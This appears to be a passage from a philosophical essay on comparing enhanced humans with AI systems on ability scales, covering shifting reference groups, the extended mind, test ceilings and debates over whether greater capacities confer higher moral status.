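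"Posthuman" can also describe ability. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. It lists three such capacities: healthspan (how long someone stays healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Like Good's and Chalmers's definitions, this one uses the human maximum as its point of comparison. Taken literally, "a being" could include an AI, but the paper is about people who might become posthuman, and the word normally implies human origin.

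Under Bostrom's definition, exceeding the human maximum in one capacity is enough to make someone posthuman, so the definition doesn't amount to a ranking. Someone who stayed vigorous until 170 but had an ordinary memory would be posthuman, while someone who raised all her mental abilities to the level of the best living person would not, because she wouldn't have exceeded the human maximum in any of them. Bostrom imagines a person who crosses this line. At first, she follows difficult arguments more easily and remembers names when she needs them, which is still within the human range. By her 170th birthday, she has invented new art forms and speaks a language for thoughts that unenhanced people can't have.

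The argument for a single scale is that if a rank describes how well someone or something does a task, the origin of the ability doesn't matter. For example, if a program and a person with an implant each translate 95 of 100 legal sentences correctly, they are equally good at the task. Morris and colleagues already judge machines by capabilities and not processes, and the same principle could also apply to enhanced humans.

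This argument works for single tasks, but ranking whole minds raises the familiar problem of how to weight different tasks. Even with the screen, people differ from machines in that they usually make up the reference group. An enhanced person can therefore be ranked while also being part of the group against which everyone else is ranked.

### When the reference group improves

Suppose adults average 100 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and a machine scores 135. That is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, at the 99th percentile. Then suppose people start using an enhancement while the machine stays the same.

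| Change among people | The machine's percentile |
|---|---|
| None | 99th |
| Everyone gains 15 points | 91st |
| A random 5% gain 30 points | 97th |
| The top 5% gain 30 points | 95th |
| The bottom 5% gain 30 points | 99th |

In the third row, the machine still outperforms 99 per cent of the unenhanced people but only about 63 per cent of the enhanced ones:

0.95 × 99.0 + 0.05 × 63.1 ≈ 97.2.

The last three rows have the same average gain, so the effect on the machine's rank depends on who gets the enhancement. Current drugs would hardly change that rank. Methylphenidate's overall effect is about 3 points on this test, which would leave the machine at the 98th percentile even if every adult took the drug.

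A machine can lose the "Superhuman" level more easily, because it must outperform 100 per cent of humans and a single enhanced person could match it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar imagines a brain chip with the abilities of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to a review of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Deep Blue stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second, so a person with the chip could play it on equal terms. If someone had Stockfish on such a chip, Stockfish would no longer outperform 100 per cent of humans. Any program that a person could install would lose the top level in the same way, however good it was.

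#### The Flynn effect

Psychologists already deal with a reference group that improves. Average IQ test results rose for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. In 1984, James Flynn reported that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. At that rate, everyone gains 15 points in fifty years, so the change in the second row of the table has roughly happened already, without brain implants or embryo selection.

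Test makers periodically give the questions to a new sample and reset the average to 100. A machine that scored 135 on twenty-year-old norms would score about 129 on new ones with the same answers, dropping from the 99th percentile to the 97th.

The gains were larger on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, so people probably had not become 14 points more intelligent in every respect. Separate scores describe the change better than a single IQ does. Enhancement would probably be uneven too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* says that biomedical enhancements aim to improve specific capacities rather than whole persons, and that they involve trade-offs.

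#### Choosing a date

Economists avoid a similar problem by stating wages in the prices of a particular year. Machines could likewise be ranked against the unenhanced adults of 2025, and their ranks wouldn't change if people later enhanced themselves. Bostrom's definition of a posthuman works this way if "current" means when he wrote it. The alternative is to rate tasks by what they demand. A machine's level on such a scale also doesn't fall when people improve.

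A fixed date has drawbacks. The people of 2025 can't take a test written in 2060, so researchers would have to keep using old questions, which developers might have used to train their machines. Someone also has to decide which technology was already normal on that date. The reviewer of Agar's book points out that computers have already raised human intellectual abilities far beyond what was possible in the late eighteenth century.

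The choice of date can even decide whether an enhancement counts as large. Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it takes an ability to a level within or close to what people can currently reach, and radical if it goes far beyond that. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones. Each generation would get used to its new abilities, which would become the norm, and then take another modest step. If each of ten generations gained 10 IQ points, no step would look dramatic to the people who took it, but the last generation would be 100 points, or nearly seven standard deviations, above the original unenhanced people.

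Someone deciding whether to use a machine today may need the current reference group instead. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Comparing one with a driver who has no modern safety aids wouldn't be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Both old and new baselines can be useful, so any claim should include the date and the permitted equipment.

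### Where a person ends and her tools begin

Defining a group of "unenhanced people" also requires a rule for what belongs to a person and what is only her equipment. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that the skin and skull don't mark that boundary. They compare three people who have to judge whether a shape on a screen would fit into a slot. The first rotates the shape in her head. The second presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does.

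Clark and Chalmers compare two people playing the video game Tetris, one who can rotate pieces with a button and one who can do so with an implant. They think the implant is clearly part of its user's thinking. The button does the same job, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the player's head. Turning a piece by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and players often use it to find out whether a piece fits.

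They then make a similar argument about beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there, much as another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the address before he looked it up, just as Inga did. They identify four features of the case:

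- Otto nearly always has the notebook and uses it whenever it is relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He trusts it automatically.
- It is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers see some merit in the possible objection that a mind consists only of what it can bring to a task in any surroundings, but they answer that the connection to a resource has to be reliable, not necessarily internal. An engineer who always carries a calculator can depend on it about as much as one who has a calculator implanted. Even internal memory is not fully reliable, since Inga loses the use of hers when she is asleep or drunk.

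Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, objects that the notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him a conscious thought. She also imagines Otto sharing it with his twin, Ingo, with each trusting the other's notes as much as his own. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too, so two people have literally the same beliefs and neither has special access to his own. She avoids this by restricting the mind, strictly speaking, to what is conscious at the moment. That excludes the notebook, but also everything Inga remembers and isn't thinking about.

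Gertler's rule may suit a theory of the self, but it would work poorly for testing ability, because a vocabulary test mostly measures stored knowledge. Her example of the twins does raise a problem for rankings. If a million people use the same AI assistant and it counts as part of each of them, the reference group includes that program's abilities a million times.

#### AI assistants

Most AI assistants fit Otto's four features less well than his notebook does. A phone is usually within reach and answers quickly, but a careful user checks its answers and never accepted most of the information in advance. Clark and Chalmers thought in 1998 that the internet would usually lack several of the features, while some files on a person's own computer might qualify. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with online services become vulnerable if those services fail.

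Clark expects the boundary to move. His *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) says that it is basic to human nature to build thinking systems with non-biological parts, and Stephen Downes quotes him as saying that we will routinely extend our minds with more personalised AI. Others doubt that the existing idea of the extended mind is enough. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept for generative AI, using drawing and writing as examples. A program that suggests the end of a sentence before the writer has decided what to say does more than store something for her. Biempica (2026), in *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, objects that the extended mind has no robust test for separating real parts of a thinking process from background conditions that merely affect it.

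Until such a test exists, testers can report how someone does with and without the equipment, and leave open which result counts as the person's own. On a memory test, Otto might get nearly everything right with his notebook and almost nothing without it, and a doctor would want to know both results. If surgeons can't remove or switch off an implant, the best substitute for a result without it is one from before the operation.

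The same rule should apply to machines. If Otto may use his notebook, a language model should be allowed to use notes its harness saved last week. If the notes don't count because they are outside the model, the notebook shouldn't count either. Existing comparisons don't always follow this rule. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra could save notes and the human players could not, though the notes partly made up for the humans' better memory of earlier moves.

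### Tests that run out at the top

IQ tests commonly have a maximum score of about 160. Even that score is an extrapolation, because a sample of 2,000 people will probably include nobody who reaches it. Two enhanced people with true abilities equivalent to 170 and 200 would both get the maximum score, as would any machine that answered every question correctly.

This limit can also distort the measured effect of an enhancement. Suppose a drug adds 30 points to everyone. A person who starts at 100 will show the whole gain, but one who starts at 145 will show only 15 points before reaching the limit. The drug would appear to help low scorers more than high scorers. Stimulants do show that pattern, and test limits might explain part of it, though they can't explain why some of the best performers got worse.

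Harder questions would help, but people have to write them. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* suggests that we may be no more able to imagine a radically enhanced person's thoughts than chimpanzees are to understand human philosophy. Enhanced people could write questions for each other, but unenhanced examiners might not be able to tell which questions were good.

Contests avoid this problem because the opponents set the difficulty. A chess rating has no highest value, although it can't measure a gap when one side wins every game. Enhanced people might fill such gaps. Suppose a machine is 2,000 rating points above the best unenhanced player. If nine enhanced players were spaced 200 points apart between them, each player could expect to score about 24 per cent against the next one up, and the ten measurable gaps would add up to 2,000. Weaker versions of the machine could also fill the gap.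 The method assumes that the gaps can be added together, which would fail if, for example, enhanced people had a style of play that gave machines unusual trouble. It also works only for abilities that people can test in contests.

### Agar's two ideals

Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* distinguishes an objective ideal of enhancement from an anthropocentric one. These are two views of how an enhancement's value depends on its size, not two scales of ability. McBain's review of the book (2014) explains that under the objective ideal, an enhancement is more valuable the more it raises a capacity. Under the anthropocentric ideal, its value depends on human standards, so a larger enhancement can be worth less than a smaller one. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) gives an example in which an extra 100 IQ points make someone's life better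 but an extra 500 make it worse.

Both ideals need some measure of how much a capacity has increased, so Agar's argument is compatible with putting people and machines on one scale. It does give a reason not to assume that a person gains by moving up that scale.

The difference depends on two kinds of benefit. Chess can bring prize money, which someone could also get in other ways, and the experience of planning an attack or working out an ending, which comes only from playing. A person with Deep Blue on a chip might win more money but lose the experience of slowly becoming good. Agar also thinks we value achievements partly because we can imagine what they are like for the person achieving them. As McBain describes it, anyone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences, but not what a "Super-Robo-Messi" would experience.

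This seems right about some activities but is harder to apply to others. If a researcher could find a cure for a cancer only after an enormous enhancement, most patients wouldn't mind that her thinking had become alien to them. Agar accepts that radical enhancement would have great practical benefits. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that brilliant descendants could presumably find problems hard enough to interest them, and that chess might still leave room for ingenuity among players with chips. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, treats Agar's worry as an example of giving some preference to the values of our present way of life, even when enhancement promises significant goods.

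The two ideals rarely diverge in this way for machines. A company buys a translation program for the quality of its translations, not for any experience of learning a language. A rank that justifies buying a machine can therefore be a poor reason for a person to enhance herself.

Agar's definition of enhancement, which counts only changes that take a capacity beyond human norms, creates a smaller problem. Under this definition, a median student whom Ritalin moves to the 67th percentile for recall is not enhanced. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that the definition also seems to include a drug for gaining enormous amounts of weight. Excluding that drug requires judging which capacities are worth increasing. Bostrom finds the same difficulty within cognition, since it isn't obvious how much a person should forget.

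### Three hard cases

A student on a stimulant, a woman with an AI implant and a fast copy of a brain show how much the schemes differ. Only the student is a realistic case. Hall's classes and the DeepMind levels were made for AI, so they have to be extended to cover the two imaginary cases.

| Case | Hall's classes | Percentile levels | Ability profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student on methylphenidate | Diahuman | Emerging overall; Competent at recall | Small gains in recall and attention |
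| Woman with an always-on AI implant | Diahuman without it; perhaps near epihuman with it | Emerging without it; perhaps Competent or higher with it | Large gains in knowledge; uncertain gains in judgement |
| Accountant's brain copy at a million times normal speed | Hyperhuman by amount of work; diahuman by quality of thought | Emerging at first; possibly much higher within hours | Almost unchanged except for speed |

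#### The student

The drug leaves the student well within the human range, so she is diahuman on Hall's scale before and after taking it. She ranks as "Emerging" as a general system on the DeepMind levels, because no single person has the breadth that "Competent" requires.

For recall alone, a student's level depends on where she starts. If the drug has its average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, a student at the 40th percentile rises to the 57th, and from Emerging to Competent. Another student rises from the 60th to the 75th and stays Competent, although the drug has helped her just as much. An ability profile shows both changes, so it describes this case best.

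#### The woman with the implant

Suppose the implant contains a language model like those of 2026, and she can consult it silently at any time. She is like the student without it, but with it she has more general knowledge than any unaided person and can write programs in languages she never learned. It is unclear whether she is epihuman, because she falls into the gap Hall left between the best individual and a thousand bright people.

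A person working with an AI model might reach a general level that neither reaches alone, because the person can keep learning from experience and the model has greater breadth. But the person has to know when to trust the model. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. If the person accepts every suggestion, the results will mostly be the model's.

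The schemes disagree here mainly over whether the implant is part of the person. If it is, she belongs to the reference group, and the same model running on a laptop cannot be Superhuman at anything she can do equally well with the implant. If the implant is only a tool, the model can be Superhuman even when it runs in her implant.

#### The copied accountant

Disagreement is widest over how to classify a copy of an ordinary accountant's whole mind that runs a million times faster than the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes call uploading a mind "radical enhancement", which makes the copy an enhanced human. Chalmers would classify it as AI. The copy's abilities are the same either way, but if it counts as human, it joins the group that machines are compared against, and many machines could lose their superhuman status on timed tasks.

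At a million times normal speed, the accountant has as much working time as the million very bright people in Hall's picture of a hyperhuman AI, at least for tasks that one person can do in sequence. But she isn't as bright as they are. If some discoveries are beyond her however long she tries, she may do as much work as a hyperhuman AI, but only at the diahuman level.

Her percentile level depends on whether the test is timed. On an untimed test, she scores as she did in her own body. But a one-hour exam gives her 114 years of subjective time, enough to learn Portuguese from a textbook and then answer the questions, if her memory lasts. She could therefore rise from an Emerging to a Competent general system within a day, without any further change to the copy.

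An ability profile would miss most of this. DeepMind's framework leaves speed out of its ten faculties, and the AGI Score gives it no more than ten points. A tester using either one would see an ordinary accountant with, at most, a good mark for speed.

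## Whether higher ability gives higher moral status

The accountant's copy can be diahuman, hyperhuman or merely Emerging, depending on the scheme, but the owner of the computer can't tell from these labels whether it would be wrong to switch her off, because that depends on her moral status. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), a being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. For example, kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, whereas smashing the neighbour's window wrongs only the neighbour.

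Most people think ordinary adults have full moral status and other animals have less. Philosophers usually attribute the difference to mental capacities, such as self-awareness or planning for the future. If such capacities give people higher moral status than dogs, much greater capacities might give an enhanced person or a machine higher status than ordinary people.

### Degrees and thresholds

Moral status might come in degrees, so that any increase in the relevant capacity raises it. Or it might depend on a threshold, so that everyone above the threshold has the same status, just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence, however easily they passed.

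Suppose the capacity that matters is practical reasoning, the ability to work out what to do and why. Four imaginary beings have these scores for it:

| View of moral status | Dog (10) | Weaker reasoner (60) | Stronger reasoner (90) | Radically enhanced person (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the score | 10 | 60 | 90 | 500 |
| One threshold, at 50 | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
| Two thresholds, at 50 and 300 | Partial | Full | Full | Higher than full |

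On the proportional view, the stronger reasoner matters one and a half times as much as the weaker one. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, knows of nobody who believes this. Both threshold views give the two reasoners equal moral status and differ only in the status they give the enhanced person.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, calls a threshold strong if no improvement beyond it changes a being's moral status, and weak if only large improvements do. He compares weak thresholds to the classes at a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary a lot in how well they speak Spanish, but someone who speaks it much better than they do belongs in the advanced class.

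Critics call any threshold for moral status arbitrary, because a being just below it has almost the same capacities as one just above it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* answers that crossing the threshold brings a moderate rather than radical rise in status. A smaller rise makes the threshold less unfair, but it also narrows the gap that many people see between themselves and the most intelligent animals.

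Babies are harder to account for, because a newborn can't plan or give reasons, and many adult animals have greater mental abilities, yet most people give the baby full status. The baby's species doesn't explain this well either. McMahan imagines a "superchimp" with the mind of a ten-year-old child, which seems to deserve a ten-year-old's status although other chimpanzees lack its abilities. So mental ability has trouble explaining even the statuses people assign now, before enhanced humans or intelligent machines are considered.

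### Bess's three categories

Bess (2018), in *Eight Kinds of Critters*, classifies the moral standing of beings that might exist over the coming century. His eight subgroups include modified animals, bioenhanced humans, and advanced robots and AI. He divides them into three moral and legal categories (animals, persons and presumed persons) and describes the moral attributes and legal rights of each. He concludes that six of the eight subgroups should be treated as persons or as if they were persons.

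Treating a being as a person is useful when nobody can tell whether it is one. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent before it knows whether he is, and it could likewise presume that a robot that pleads not to be dismantled is a person. But if that presumption is wrong and the robot has no interests, any money spent on protecting it could have helped someone who has them.

Bess's categories don't match rankings by ability. An enhanced human and a robot with different abilities could both be treated as persons, with obligations as well as rights. The scheme has no category above persons, which implies that nobody matters more than a person, and philosophers disagree about that. The AGI Score also stops at human level, but only because its designers chose not to measure anything higher.

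### Whether a being could rank above a person

Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) is the main defence of a single, strong threshold. Agar and McMahan both quote from it, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being is a person if it can reason about what to do and take part in mutual accountability, in which people answer to each other for their actions.
2. All persons have the same moral status, however well they do these things.
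3. Enhancement would increase capacities that persons already have.
4. Enhancement would therefore produce an enhanced person, not a being with a higher status.

Buchanan adds that the idea of a higher status is unconvincing until someone describes the threshold for it. He accepts that failing to imagine such a threshold doesn't prove it impossible.

#### McMahan's new capacities

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing capacities, but he rejects the third premise. Human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from combined improvements in capacities that animals already had. Enhancement might likewise produce something new in "supra-persons", whose mental capacities would exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of any other animal.

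He suggests that supra-persons might have two new capacities. One is the strong kind of free will that many philosophers doubt we have. The other is the ability to experience another person's mental states directly while still reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Someone who felt exactly what a colleague felt when she insulted him might be a better moral agent than someone who had to guess.

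McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the view that we already share the highest status "too congenial to be true". That is a good reason to examine the view carefully, though a convenient belief can still be correct.

#### DeGrazia's two models

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2022) uses two models of moral status discussed by the philosopher David DeGrazia. The Respect Model puts persons above other animals because persons can reason and be accountable. The Interests Model gives the same status to every being that can feel, though different interests can justify different treatment.

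DeGrazia concedes to Buchanan's critics that anyone who accepts the Respect Model should also accept that a status above ours is possible. Accountability comes in degrees, since even a trained dog is slightly accountable for biting a visitor. If our much greater accountability raises us above the dog, a similar gap could raise other beings above us. But DeGrazia tentatively prefers the Interests Model, which has no levels of status.

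Terrill goes further and argues that the Respect Model requires either a higher status for "post-persons" or a lower one for us. This conclusion depends heavily on his definitions. He defines post-persons as having a higher status than ordinary people and assumes that they will exist. He reasons that if full status is the maximum, post-persons must have it and ordinary people must drop to partial status. Buchanan could answer that if our status is already the maximum, no being fits the definition. People who can reason and answer for their actions don't lose those capacities when better reasoners exist.

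#### Agar's induction

Agar denies that the second premise holds for all possible persons. We observe equality only within the human range, so the observation fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one. He then argues that higher statuses probably exist, because we already know of three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and the capacity for practical reasoning can increase without limit.

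The existence of three levels of moral status is weak evidence for a fourth, especially since one of the three is the level assigned to rocks.

Agar also explains why nobody can describe the higher threshold. If it is a form of reasoning that we lack, we could fully understand it only if we could reason that way ourselves. He therefore wants us to defer to sincere beings who are much more intelligent than us, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

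However, mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and the people who defer to them know this. History gives less reason to trust powerful people's claims about their own moral rank. Aristotle, who was certainly intelligent and may have been sincere, argued that some people were natural slaves because they lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight.

#### Whether the rest of us would lose protection

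Agar thinks creating post-persons would be wrong even if they behaved perfectly. He considers two explanations for why we may not sacrifice one person to benefit others. One is that a person can reason, and the other is that a person has the highest status of anyone involved. He prefers the second because people already experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If he is right, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us.

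In the terms used for ability tests, the first explanation is criterion-referenced, so a person's protection doesn't depend on who else exists. The second is norm-referenced, so a person can lose protection without changing, just as the woman in the imaginary town fell in percentile when her neighbours took chess lessons. The first seems more plausible. If someone asks why doctors may not experiment on a patient without her consent, the natural answer is about the patient, not about whether anyone more important exists.

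Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's reply to worries about higher status fails, but he does not share Agar's conclusion. He holds that enhancing people to a higher moral status need not make the overall distribution of immunity to harm worse. Unenhanced people might become less protected while enhanced people become more protected. Whether that is objectionable depends partly on whether we compare unenhanced people's protection with what they had before or consider everyone's protection together.

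### One seat in a helicopter

Suppose a flood has trapped an enhanced woman and an unenhanced man, and the only helicopter has one free seat. If her enhancement is a dose of Ritalin, none of these philosophers has given a reason to prefer her, because she is still well within the human range. Their positions differ only if her capacities are as far beyond his as McMahan imagines. The philosophers mostly discuss sacrifice, so the table extends their views to rescue.

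| Position | Who has the stronger claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Neither, as far as status goes | Both are persons |
| McMahan | Possibly the woman | New capacities might give her a higher status |
| DeGrazia's preferred model | Whoever has more to lose | Their status is equal, but their interests may differ |
| Agar | The woman, if she is a post-person | Her needs take precedence |
| Douglas | Possibly the woman | Buchanan has not ruled out a higher status |

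McMahan offers some numbers for illustration. If we may kill one innocent person only when there is no other way to save a thousand others from being murdered, he finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would also be enough. Each supra-person would then count for 1.05 to 1.11 ordinary people. If the same ratio applied to rescues, the woman would have a slightly stronger claim than the man, but a weaker one than two unenhanced people who could share the seat.

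Even a slight advantage would decide who gets the seat if the pilot always took the person with the stronger claim. The pilot could instead hold a lottery weighted by status. At a ratio of 1.11 to 1, the woman would have about a 53 per cent chance of the seat and the man 47 per cent.

The Interests Model may not help the man either. If the woman would live another 200 years if rescued and he would live another 40, she has more to lose, and that could justify rescuing her first even though they have equal status. Rejecting higher moral status therefore doesn't guarantee unenhanced people equal treatment.

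Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radically enhanced people would have lower moral status than ours. He expects them to control their own mental states, perhaps with implants that use light to stimulate brain cells. This would make them less vulnerable, and he thinks moral status depends on vulnerability. His argument is more convincing for pain than for drowning, because the woman may be able to switch off her fear but will still die if the helicopter leaves without her.

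The pilot might also have a reason, unrelated to her moral status, to take the woman. If she is the only person who can repair a failing dam, rescuing her could save everyone downstream. The pilot would have the same reason to take an unenhanced engineer with that ability, and the reason would disappear if the dam were sound.

### Machines that may feel nothing

None of these arguments requires a biological body. Under Buchanan's criterion, an AI that could reason and be accountable would be a person, and McMahan's and Agar's arguments could give a more capable AI higher moral status than ours. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explicitly includes AI in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. He thinks a being might surpass our moral standing by having far more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality, or by having a valuable capacity we can't conceive of.

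A machine might have great ability but no conscious experience, and the schemes for ranking ability exclude consciousness by design. On the Interests Model, a machine that feels nothing has no moral status, even if it outperforms humans at every task, so a mouse that can feel would have a stronger moral claim.

Under the Respect Model, such a machine could more easily have moral status. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. He also notes that, on some plausible views, autonomy requires consciousness. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* describes wider disagreement among philosophers. Some hold that consciousness is sufficient for moral status, others that it is necessary, and others that it is neither.

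Present machines might have a little moral status, though far less than persons. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, claims that some machines that existed or were foreseeable at the time have about as much as plants and trees. Later gains in ability would refute this claim only if the new abilities were of a kind that matters morally.

Machines would also be hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person that can split into a hundred copies and later merge, and he doubts there is a definite answer to whether it counts as one person or a hundred. If every copy counted fully, an owner could give a machine priority over a whole village in a flood rescue by copying it just beforehand. If all the copies together counted as one person, a copy that had lived apart for years and made its own friends would have no separate claim. Backups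 matter too, because a robot that had saved its memory that morning would lose only a few hours of memories if the flood destroyed it.

### What a rank adds to a moral judgement

A total score or a level is little evidence of moral status because it doesn't show which abilities produced it. Brennan gives the example of an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour. The enhancement is radical, but it gives no serious reason to think that the runner's moral status has changed. Stockfish's superhuman skill at chess gives no serious reason to think that it has higher moral status either.

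An ability profile can be more useful. If accountability matters, tests of metacognition and social cognition may help show whether a machine can notice its own mistakes and respond to other people's reasons. The tests would still have to show that the machine has these capacities and doesn't just produce the right answers. The results could then be evidence that it has crossed a threshold, but putting the threshold there would need a moral argument. Ability tests can't provide that argument or show whether the machine should obey us, which was the other sense of Hall's "hypo".

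Ability can also change a being's duties to others without changing what others owe it. If a child is drowning and two adults are on the beach, the strong swimmer has a duty to go in that the weak swimmer may not have. But the strong swimmer doesn't matter more, and if both adults were drowning, swimming ability would be no reason to save the strong swimmer first.
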